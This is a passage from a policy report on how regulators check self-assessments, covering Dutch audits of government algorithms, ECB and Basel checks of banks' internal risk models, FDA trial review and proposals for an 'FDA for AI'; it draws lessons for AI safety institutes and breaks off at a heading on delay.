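| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which firms get COVID-19 support | Failed: weak IT controls |
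| Tax administration's benefits department | Awards housing benefits | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed: no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | Failed: unclear responsibilities with its supplier |
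| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Failed: could not verify the algorithm itself |

An algorithm used for sensitive decisions can meet the standard. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), one of the systems that passed was the driver testing office's, which decides whether somebody may keep driving.

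Most of the failures were ordinary. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone without permission could therefore have altered or leaked the data behind housing benefits or pensions. An impact assessment that describes a model's accuracy might never mention this problem, and its readers would have no reason to suspect it.

The passport photograph system had more serious problems. The identity office had outsourced the algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what, and it could not verify for itself that the software judged photographs correctly. If the software rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often, for example, the office might not notice. The office had also not assessed the consequences for data protection.

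The police used the Criminality Anticipation System to predict where and when incidents were likely to happen. They did not check it for bias, so they had no basis for saying whether it was biased.

The minister responsible for digital policy promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed at odds with the minister's intentions. It could only recommend that the responsible minister press the two organisations to act. The court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off a system for assessing personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

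### The count of 433 AI systems

Nine algorithms are too few to show how common these problems are. In 2024, the court asked 70 government organisations about all the AI systems they were using or had used, and they reported 433. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 had been shut down. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) puts the number in regular use at 120.

Dutch central government organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the 433 AI systems, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The same was true of almost half of the systems in regular use, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024). For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the systems met expectations, in some cases because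 nobody had set a goal for them.

These numbers probably overstate the danger to the public, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as converting speech to text. But the share of systems without a proper assessment may be higher than the court reported, because the organisations supplied the numbers themselves and could have forgotten systems or described a brief discussion as a risk assessment.

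The organisations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". The court saw an incentive to do so, because the EU's AI Act places extra conditions on high-risk systems. In a presentation of the results, van Noordt (2024) quoted one organisation that had provisionally marked its simpler systems as minimal risk and its advanced image and text systems as limited risk. The organisation said that once it did the actual classification, "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems". It had assigned the first labels without an assessment, though they may have been honest guesses.

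Only 5% of the systems were in the government's public algorithm register. In August 2025, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that organisations were still registering too few systems for adequate oversight of high-risk uses, according to PrivacyWeb's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). NL Times reports that the police have stopped using their crime-forecasting system. The 2024 count remains the newest AI item in the Netherlands Court of Audit's list of work on government technology, *ICT and open data*. The next item, from January 2025, reports that the government similarly adopted cloud services without thoroughly considering the risks.

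### Access and initiative

The public auditors in the two countries differed in what they could see and in who chose what they examined. The last column of the table uses the five levels of checking.

| Checker | What it examined | Who chose the cases | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Employers' public web pages | The researchers, by random sample | Completeness |
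| New York City's department | Bias audits that 32 companies had posted | Mostly complainants; the 32 came from published lists | Completeness, with many likely errors |
| New York State Comptroller | The same bias audits, plus the department's staff and records | The Comptroller | Reasoning for the bias audits, evidence for the department's work |
| Court of Audit, 2022 | Nine algorithms and the controls around them | The court, by risk | Evidence |
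| Court of Audit, 2024 | Statements from 70 organisations | The court | Only whether an assessment existed |

The Comptroller learned more from the same bias audits than the city's department did, so skill and method can matter as much as access, at least at the lower levels. But even skilled auditors would have needed the applicant records behind the ratios to check whether an employer's figures were true, and their audit covered the department, not the employers.

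The Court of Audit had access to the organisations that used the algorithms, and it found problems that no published document would have revealed. It examined nine algorithms closely in 2022, but to learn about hundreds, it had to rely on what the organisations told it. A checking body could combine both methods by collecting statements from every organisation and then inspecting a sample, partly chosen at random so that an organisation that labels its system "minimal risk" cannot count on avoiding inspection.

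In its summaries of the 2022 audit, the court does not describe running the algorithms on its own test cases or comparing their decisions with what later happened to people. The passport photograph system shows why an auditor might need such checks. The identity office had no independent evidence that the software worked, so even an auditor with full access to its files would have needed the supplier's records, or the software and a set of photographs to test it on.

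## How financial supervisors check banks' own risk models

Bank supervisors can inspect a firm's records and order it to act on what they find, whereas the Netherlands Court of Audit could only recommend changes after examining an agency's records. Much of the supervisors' work is checking a kind of self-assessment. A large bank uses its own statistical models to estimate how much it could lose, and the estimate helps determine how much capital the law requires it to hold.

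### Why banks may use their own models

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors set minimum capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and investments, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness.

Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to medium-sized companies and must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets. If the rules assign these loans a standard weight of 100%, the bank needs €80 million. If its own model justifies a weight of 60%, it needs only €48 million and can use the other €32 million to lend more or to pay its shareholders.

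The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, allows banks' own risk models in its standards, which member countries then write into law. The €32 million is the argument against these models, and the argument for them is that a bank can use years of repayment records to tell a thriving manufacturer from a struggling one, while a standard weight can treat both alike.

A bank can understate its risk without lying. For example, an average of 1% of its business borrowers might have defaulted each year over the past five years, but 1.8% over the past 15, which include a recession. An analyst who considers the recession unrepresentative may choose the shorter period in good faith, and nobody at the bank has a financial reason to object.

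### Approval and internal validation

A bank may use its own model to set its capital only after a supervisor has approved the model. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks. In its annual report for 2025, the ECB counts 77 new investigations of internal models, mostly done on the banks' premises. Over 90% were prompted by requests from banks, for example to approve a new model or a major change, and the ECB initiated about 5%. The investigations produced an average of 16 findings each, almost half of them severe.

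The ECB can attach conditions when it approves a model. An obligation requires the bank to fix a problem by a deadline. A limitation restricts the model or raises the capital figure it produces until the bank has fixed the problem. A bank that ignores either can lose permission to use the model. It would then have to use a simpler method, such as the standard weights, which usually means holding more capital.

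Before a supervisor checks a model, the bank is supposed to have tested it, using staff who did not build it. American supervisors call the aim "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the people doing it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. They examine the model's design and data, compare its output with what later happened, and keep monitoring it after launch.

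The American guidance has become formally weaker. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, on which banks had long based their validation work. The new text sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew their 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

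The revised guidance covers conventional statistical models and simpler forms of AI but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A large American bank that scores loan applicants with a statistical model can therefore use the guidance to validate the model. If the bank uses an AI agent instead, the guidance says only that the bank's general risk management should determine the controls.

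### The Targeted Review of Internal Models

Supervisors' approval and banks' internal validation had not made European banks' risk models reliable enough. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that models at different banks gave different results for reasons unrelated to risk, so the ECB re-examined already-approved models. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes this project, which ran from early 2016 to the second quarter of 2021. Inspectors worked on site from 2017 to 2019 and carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks, which held over 85% of the assets of all banks under direct ECB supervision.

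| Type of model | Investigations | How often inspectors found severe problems |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, households and small firms | 85 | 67% had one in estimating how often borrowers default; 95% of those that looked at losses after default had one there |
| Credit risk, larger firms and other borrowers that rarely default | 76 | 96% had one in estimating defaults or the losses that follow |
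| Market risk (losses from price changes) | 31 | About 60% had one in the main method for estimating losses |
| Counterparty risk (a trading partner fails to pay) | 8 | About 60% had one in validation and governance |

The review produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. The ECB followed up with 253 formal decisions, some still in preparation when it published its report. Nearly three-quarters of the decisions contained at least one limitation, so those banks had to hold more capital even before they repaired the model.

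The ECB estimated that these limitations, together with the model changes it approved during its review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion, and lower the banks' main capital ratio by an average of 0.71 percentage points. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described the €275 billion as risk that the banks had undercounted.

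That description is broadly fair, but it doesn't mean the banks cheated. The ECB traced some findings to unclear rules, or to national supervisors who had read the same rule differently before the ECB took over. It also chose credit models partly because they were large or seemed to perform poorly, so a random sample might have produced fewer severe findings. Even so, the inspectors found these problems in models that supervisors had already approved, which is a reason to re-examine a self-assessment after accepting it.

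The ECB also had to make 200 investigations comparable. Its teams used the same data requests and inspection methods, and a central group of specialists compared their reports so that similar faults led to similar findings. Some of these specialists came from national supervisors, partly to prevent national bias.

### Common test portfolios

Supervisors can also give every bank the same set of hypothetical or shared investments and ask it to estimate their risk with its own model. Because the investments are identical, differences between the estimates must come from the models or from how the banks apply them.

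Suppose four banks estimate the possible loss on the same portfolio at €9 million, €10 million, €11 million and €4 million. The supervisor would want to question the fourth bank, which may have used data from a calmer period or noticed a hedge that the others overlooked. The supervisor can therefore use the comparison to choose which estimates to investigate, but not to determine which are correct. If all four banks had left the same recession out of their data, their estimates could agree and still be too low.

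The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, compares banks' model results every year. The European Central Bank used these comparisons to help choose which credit models to inspect for its review. An AI safety institute could similarly give several developers the same test cases and compare their results, as long as it kept the cases secret enough that nobody could train a model on them.

### Back-testing

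Supervisors have a more direct check for market risk. Each day, a bank with a trading business estimates how much it could lose the next day, at a confidence level of 99%. If the estimate is €20 million, the loss should exceed that on only one day in a hundred. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception. A sound model should produce around 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

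The number of exceptions varies by chance, so the Basel Committee sorts the results into green, amber (formerly yellow) and red zones. The supervisor multiplies the bank's modelled risk by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions. For three models, the table gives the chance of landing in each zone, assuming that exceptions occur independently.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Sound model (exceeded on 1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) | Very faulty model (4% of days) |
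|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 2.7% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 42.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 54.5% |

If a bank's modelled risk is €100 million, the multiplier brings its capital requirement to €150 million in the green zone. A fifth exception raises the requirement to €170 million, and a tenth raises it to €200 million, a third more than in the green zone. The increase applies whether or not anyone has found what is wrong with the model.

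A sound model has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of landing in the red zone, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a red result. Amber results are harder to interpret because a sound model will produce one about one year in nine. The Basel Committee accepts that accurate models can land in the amber zone, but it considers inaccurate models the more likely cause.

A green result is only limited evidence that a bank's model is accurate. A model whose limit is exceeded twice as often as the bank claims still has a 44% chance of a green result, because a year is too short to detect the error reliably. The count also leaves out the size of losses, so losses of €21 million and €2 billion each count as one exception. Bad days also tend to cluster in a crisis, so the probabilities in the table are only approximate.

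The European Commission has postponed applying the latest trading-book rules in the EU until 1 January 2027, so banks there still follow earlier ones.

### Reports by skilled persons

When British regulators lack the staff or expertise to answer a question about a firm, they can also order a report from an independent expert, called a skilled person report, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The two regulators that use this power are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets.

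The PRA's *Reports by skilled persons* explains that the regulator can appoint the expert itself or require the firm to provide the report. In the second case, the firm appoints the expert, but the Act requires the regulator to have nominated or approved that person. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the FCA always sets the scope and the firm always pays.

In practice, the firm usually hires the expert. The FCA used the power in 31 cases in 2025/26 and appointed the expert itself in only five. The 19 reviews completed that year cost an average of £2.5 million. The PRA's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) lists 14 reviews, half as many as the year before, at an estimated total cost of £7.0 million. The firms contracted with the experts in all 14.

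An expert who wants more work from banks has a reason not to upset the one that is paying. Auditors in New York's bias audits have the same conflict of interest. But a bank, unlike a New York employer, needs the regulator to approve its choice of expert, and it cannot narrow the questions. The regulator could reduce the remaining conflict by appointing the expert itself and billing the firm, as the FCA did in those five cases.

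The power suits a small institute, which can use it to bring in specialists for a few months instead of employing them permanently. The institute would still need enough staff of its own to write a precise scope and recognise a weak report.

### What a banking supervisor costs

The PRA spent £350 million in the year to February 2026, and the firms it regulates paid for all of it through compulsory fees. It may spend these fees only on its statutory functions. It cut its budgeted staff by 55 full-time posts, or 4%, implying roughly 1,400 posts before the cut. Its staff supervise insurers as well as banks, and only some work on models. The PRA also charges a model maintenance fee, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final regulated fees and levies for 2026/27* (2026).

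The ECB's *Total annual fees* lists a larger levy of €690.0 million for 2025, of which the largest banks paid €659.1 million. On-site inspections cost the ECB €104.5 million. It launched 240 that year, including the 77 model investigations, so each cost very roughly €435,000 on average. The full cost is probably higher, because national supervisors also provide inspectors.

A levy lets the supervisor hire more inspectors without asking parliament for money, but the supervisor's staff may still hope for a job at a bank. In 2025, the ECB temporarily barred one departing employee from taking another job. In six other cases, it took precautions such as moving staff to different work or cutting their access to information.

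### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades so large that the press called the trader responsible the "London Whale". The bank had sophisticated models, risk limits and a resident federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the losses, described what happened in a letter to three banking regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

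The trouble began when the bank tried to reduce its capital requirements. In late 2011, senior managers told the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, to lower its risk-weighted assets. The obvious way to do this was to sell part of a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Traders estimated that selling would cost between $400 million and $516 million. Instead, the office bought more derivatives, which were supposed to offset the existing ones. Between January and March 2012, the portfolio's face value tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion.

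At the end of February, one of the bank's own models, which estimated losses in a very bad year, put the office's possible loss at $6.3 billion, over 300% more than seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The head of the team that had built the model defended it, pointing to the $33 billion of derivatives the office had just added. The traders made disastrously large purchases in the second half of March. The risk manager later testified that the forecast had been accurate.

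The office also exceeded its risk limits 330 times in four months, as Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports, and the bank then changed how it measured risk. Senate investigators found emails in which one of the bank's quantitative specialists explained how to rearrange the models to hide the growing risk, according to the newspaper Dawn.

The OCC had received reports of the broken limits and knew that the bank had changed a model, but it raised no concerns at the time. Its officials told the Senate hearing that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The OCC already had evidence that should have led it to ask questions, so more access would not have helped much.

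Back-testing was also weak here because it compares the model's estimate with the actual profit or loss, which someone has to judge when derivatives are hard to price. The London traders overvalued their holdings, and the bank's correction in July added $660 million to the portfolio's first-quarter losses. A supervisor who relied on the traders' original figures could have counted too few exceptions even if the model had been sound.

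Levin concluded that regulators should give banks less freedom to design their own models and steer them towards standard ones. He also asked whether banks should keep using one set of models for the regulator and another for managing risk or reporting to investors. The same question arises if a developer shows an institute one set of safety tests and uses another to decide whether to launch.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

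A trading desk makes or loses a known amount of money every day, while many AI harms are rare, slow to appear or never recorded. The lender in the earlier example never learns which of its rejected applicants would have repaid. A frontier developer may claim that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one is 99% if the claim is right, and still about 90% if the true risk is ten times higher. Such a decade would therefore be weak evidence for the claim, and the developer would have replaced the model long before it ended.

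Bank supervisors do most of their model checking without daily results to compare with the models' predictions. Of the ECB's 200 investigations, 161 concerned credit risk, where a loan can take years to go bad. Of those 161, 76 dealt mainly with borrowers that rarely default. Inspectors examined whether the bank had used representative data, followed its own method and validated the model properly. An AI safety institute could ask a developer for the same kind of evidence.

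Supervisors also restrict or prohibit the use of banks' own estimates when there is too little evidence to support them. When banks had too few defaults to estimate their losses, the ECB often imposed limitations that kept capital from falling too low. The Basel Committee went further and decided that banks should no longer model losses after default for some of these loans. It also decided to end the use of internal models for operational risk, which covers events such as fraud and system failures.

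This is a strong argument for applying the method to AI, but it depends on having a fallback. A bank that loses permission to use a model can use a standard weight and keep lending. No comparable standard exists for a frontier model, so an institute would have to decide in advance what happens when a safety claim is unsupported, such as a smaller release or a delay. Extra capital can cover a bank's losses, but it cannot undo a biological attack. Even a bank with few defaults has some data and can borrow more from other banks, while a frontier developer has no past AI catastrophes to count.

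For AI systems that make many decisions, a checker can produce the missing outcomes by testing the system, much as medicines regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale. Suppose an agency claims that its system wrongly refuses no more than 1% of valid benefit claims. An institute could take a random sample of 250 claims that experienced officials have confirmed are valid, and count how many the system refuses. The arithmetic is the same as for a bank. If the true rate is 1%, five or more errors would occur about 11% of the time, so that result would justify a larger sample. Ten or more would occur in about one in 4,000 samples, so the agency would have to justify standing by its figure.

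## How medicines regulators check a company's trial results

In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medicines regulator, that the medicine is safe and effective. Leaving out important evidence delays the company's own product, so it has a strong reason to hand over what the regulator asks for. In New York, by contrast, an employer can keep using a hiring tool until somebody shows that it has broken the law.

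A drug company designs its own trials, pays for them and analyses the results, so its application for approval is a form of self-assessment. The FDA checks the company's work in stages, beginning years before the company applies.

### Before the main trial

Suppose a company has a drug that it hopes will prevent heart attacks. Before giving it to volunteers, the company sends the FDA its animal results, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. If the company claims that a dose is safe for people, but animals suffered liver damage at a similar dose, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, which stops the trial until the company has dealt with the problem. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* counts 239 company responses to clinical holds in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

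Before the main trial, the company and the FDA discuss the endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial has succeeded. This guards against the company picking its best result afterwards and claiming that was the one it had planned to test. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the company measures ten unrelated outcomes, the drug has a 22% chance of appearing to work on at least one. The lender's analyst, who ran four tests and reported one, was also free to pick the best result.

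A company can ask the FDA for a formal review of its trial plan, called a special protocol assessment. The FDA received 133 of these requests in fiscal year 2025 and aims to answer each within 45 days.

The FDA has also traditionally expected two well-controlled trials, which reduces the chance of a false success from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,600 if the trials are independent. Its leaders have now decided to require only one. Richard Pazdur, the recently appointed head of the FDA's drug centre, resigned in December 2025 because the agency asked him to go along with that decision, according to Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA officials express concerns around remaining expertise, political influence at agency*.

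### Re-analysing the patients' data

When the company applies for approval, it submits its reports and a database that records each patient's treatment, test results, side effects and outcome. FDA statisticians can use the database to repeat the company's analysis and try others. Suppose the heart drug's main trial had these results.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
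| Patients who finished | 800 | 950 |
| Heart attacks among those who finished | 64 (8%) | 95 (10%) |
| Heart attacks among those who stopped early | 36 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| Heart attacks among all who started | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

The company counts only patients who finished the treatment and reports that the drug reduces heart attacks by a fifth. Its figures are accurate, but patients who stopped taking the drug had far more heart attacks than those who continued. When the statisticians include them, the benefit disappears. The lender made a similar mistake when its analyst removed loan files with blank fields.

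A careful reader of the company's report might notice that 200 patients were missing from the drug group, but she would need the patient-level data to find out what had happened to them.

### Inspecting the trial sites

The FDA sends inspectors to some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial, because re-analysis is little help if a doctor has invented the patients. The inspectors compare the company's database with medical records and consent forms. They can discover that a patient never existed or that a doctor failed to report a serious side effect.

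One such inspection discredited a large trial of the antibiotic telithromycin, sold as Ketek. FDA reviewers were worried about liver damage, so the manufacturer, Aventis, ran a safety trial with more than 24,000 patients. In 2002, it reported that Ketek was about as safe as an established antibiotic. FDA inspectors then visited the clinic that had enrolled the most patients, over 400, and found that the doctor in charge had fabricated data. She later went to prison. Inspectors found serious problems at other sites too.

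David Ross, who had reviewed the drug's safety for the FDA, wrote in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007) that FDA managers let an advisory committee see the trial's results in January 2003 without telling its members about the fraud. The committee voted 11 to 1 for approval. The FDA did not rely on the trial when it approved Ketek in 2004, but it gave weight to reports from countries where the drug was already on sale, which are much weaker evidence. In 2007, after cases of liver failure, the FDA withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

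The inspectors had done their job, but the committee never saw their finding. An AI safety institute could have the same problem if its inspectors reported to managers who could withhold the results from whoever had to act on them.

### The decision and what follows

An advisory committee consists mainly of outside doctors and scientists. They hear from both the company and the FDA's reviewers, usually in public, and can challenge a claim that goes beyond the evidence, for example that a drug saves lives when the trial showed only a small change in a blood test. The FDA does not have to follow their advice. In 2021, it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although almost none of its advisers had found the evidence of a benefit convincing.

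The FDA then approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong with the application. Preliminary figures for fiscal year 2024 show that the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones at the first attempt. Many of the others succeed later. For example, the FDA turned down elamipretide, a drug for a rare disease, after 15.5 months. The company reapplied three months later and got approval in about five weeks.

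A company may describe a rejection to its investors more favourably than the FDA's letter does. The FDA had begun publishing these letters, which let outsiders compare the two accounts. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seems to have stopped publishing them.

Even an honest trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of finding no cases at all. Among a million users, the drug would cause about 100 cases. Companies must therefore report serious side effects after approval, and the FDA can order further studies. These reports and studies test whether the trial results hold in ordinary use, which is the highest of the five levels of checking.

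### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many medicines for the whole EU, has traditionally done less re-analysis. Its assessors relied mainly on companies' summaries and study reports, as it explained when launching a pilot project (EMA, 2022). They could ask for patient-level data but did not receive it by default, according to Rueckbeil's *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (2024). Companies did submit some individual records as PDF listings, but the EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* acknowledges that this format can hinder analysis.

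In the heart drug example, a European assessor could notice the missing patients and ask the company to redo its analysis with everyone included, but she would be relying on the company for the new result.

The pilot was meant to test whether patient-level data in a usable format would improve and speed up assessments. The EMA planned to include about ten applications over two to three years from September 2022. Participants in a survey considered the data valuable, and the pilot now continues "until further notice", according to Pink Sheet's *EU Extends Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews*. The EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) reports preparations for possible routine use. Under the European Commission's proposed reform of medicines law, companies would submit the data with every initial application.

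A survey of participants is weak evidence that the data led to better decisions. The pilot is more useful as a warning that regulators may make little use of a right to request data. European assessors could already request patient-level data, but they still worked mainly from reports. An AI safety institute would probably do the same unless the law made developers routinely submit their raw test results and the institute had staff who could analyse them.

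### Fees, staff and review times

Industry fees pay for most drug review in the United States. The fees below come from *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The spending figures come from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, and the hours and review times come from the performance report.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Fee for an application with clinical data, fiscal year 2027 | $4,600,753 |
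| Annual fee for each approved product, fiscal year 2027 | $416,857 |
| Spending on drug review, fiscal year 2025 | $1.76 billion |
| Share of that spending paid by industry fees | 77% |
| Staff-years spent on drug review | 5,153 |
| Average staff time to review an application for a new drug | 7,849 hours |
| Median time to approval, priority applications | 8 months |
| Median time to approval, standard applications | 12 months |

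Those 7,849 hours are nearly four staff-years, which would cost about $890,000 at the FDA's average cost per employee. Dividing the whole $1.76 billion by the 157 original applications filed in fiscal year 2025 gives a much higher figure, about $11 million each, because the same budget also pays for advice during trials, inspections, thousands of changes to existing drugs and safety monitoring after approval. An institute that budgeted only for reviewing finished assessments could badly underestimate its costs.

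The FDA also lost some 3,500 staff in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026). The FDA's *Net Hiring Data* shows that its main drug centre shrank by 18% in fiscal year 2025, from 6,044 employees to 4,951, and had 4,888 by the end of December. Most of the fiscal year's departures came in its last three months, so the 5,153 staff-years in the table barely reflect them. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026.

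So far, the cuts seem to have had little effect on final decision dates. The FDA met nearly all its deadlines for the 53 novel drugs it approved in 2025, according to an Endpoints News analysis summarised in *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* by The FDA Group, a consultancy. But that analysis leaves out drugs still waiting for a decision. Axios' *FDA reaches "tipping point" after high-level departures* (2025) reports that biotech investors complained of missed deadlines and cancelled meetings. According to the FDA's preliminary figures, it scheduled only 83% of one common type of meeting with companies on time, against a target of 90%.

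Meeting deadlines also doesn't show how thoroughly the remaining staff checked the data. Twelve former FDA commissioners warned in December 2025 that the upheaval could harm Americans' health, and any such harm might take years to appear.

### Do fees and deadlines make the FDA lenient?

Critics say that the FDA depends too heavily on the companies it regulates. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, its funding from Congress rose by about 2% while its income from fees rose by more than 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The fees also come with deadlines, which the FDA negotiates with industry every five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Officials short of time may approve a drug whose problems they would have found with another month's work.

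The best-known evidence for this is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The first group had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, but withdrawals are rare, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data. In a 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

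The FDA still makes many decisions at the last moment. In fiscal year 2025, it gave first-attempt approval to 21 standard applications for new medicines that companies had submitted the year before. It approved 19 of them between 11.5 and 12 months after receiving them, and the other two after the 12-month deadline. Reviewers may be rushing at the end, or they may simply be using all the time available. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and cause more problems later, which would explain at least part of Carpenter's result without any leniency by reviewers.

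The trade group BIO (2026) replies that the fees do not change safety standards or force the FDA to take shortcuts. The fee structure supports part of this reply. A company pays the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides. Approved products also bring in annual fees, but a formula sets the total the FDA aims to collect, so an extra approval mostly spreads the same sum over more products. The law also requires a minimum contribution from taxpayers. In fiscal year 2025, the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million.

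According to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the agency had a backlog of overdue applications before 1992, and user fees helped clear it by paying for more reviewers. Patients therefore got new drugs sooner, which benefits them if the drugs work.

The evidence against review deadlines is stronger than the evidence that fees lead regulators to approve drugs. An AI safety institute could charge a levy, as bank supervisors do, without letting developers negotiate its timetable. If the institute misses a deadline, the assessment should not be approved automatically, just as a drug is not approved automatically when the FDA misses one.

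### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Several people have proposed a similar system for AI. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared AI with medicines on a podcast in October 2026. He said AI companies should have to prove to a regulator that their products are safe before releasing them, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said a drug company spends around a billion dollars to convince the FDA, and he thought AI needed at least a comparable requirement.

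*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a plan for prior approval of frontier models but recommends that governments do some groundwork first. Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, is more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying the drug system would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the probability of harm is hard to estimate.

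#### No agreed endpoints

Drug trials can count outcomes such as heart attacks. A frontier AI developer has no catastrophes to count, so it might instead measure whether its model helps novices plan the steps towards a biological weapon, and argue that a low score means low risk.

Medicines regulators also accept indirect measures, called surrogate endpoints, such as lower blood pressure in place of fewer strokes. These measures can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found that patients taking them died more often. Researchers discovered that mistake by counting deaths, but they have no comparable way to check whether a low score on a weapons test predicts safety. This objection is therefore serious for catastrophic risks. It is much weaker for systems such as the lender's,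 where an institute can agree in advance on an acceptable rate of wrong rejections.

#### Frequent updates

A developer may change its model many times a year, so a full review of every version would be impractical. Drug companies also make frequent changes, though usually to how they manufacture a product. In fiscal year 2025, they notified the FDA of 1,667 manufacturing changes that needed its prior approval and 1,787 that did not. But the FDA's target for reviewing a change that needs prior approval is four months, which may be longer than an AI model stays current.

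A British commission on AI in healthcare has suggested a different approach for medical devices. A new system would start with a provisional licence, like a learner driver's, and its maker would have to prove it safe in real use before getting full approval. Mills (2026), in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, reports that monitoring would continue after full approval because a system's behaviour can change over time. This approach would suit harms that are reversible and easy to detect, but it would be dangerous for a model that might help someone make a weapon, since the first sign of a problem could be an attack.

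An institute would also have to decide which updates are minor. A small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, so developers might need to run a standard set of tests on every version, with a full review only if the results shift.

#### General-purpose use

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses. It can do the same for AI in medicine, and *Certified Safe* notes that the agency had approved more than 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024. But a general-purpose model may both write code and answer medical questions, and no regulator could test every use.

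Drug approval has never covered every use either, since American doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions the FDA has not assessed. An AI regulator could approve a model for a few severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and leave lending, hiring and medicine to the authorities that already regulate them. That would make the task manageable, but an approved model could still discriminate against loan applicants, so the lender would need its own assessment.

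#### Delay

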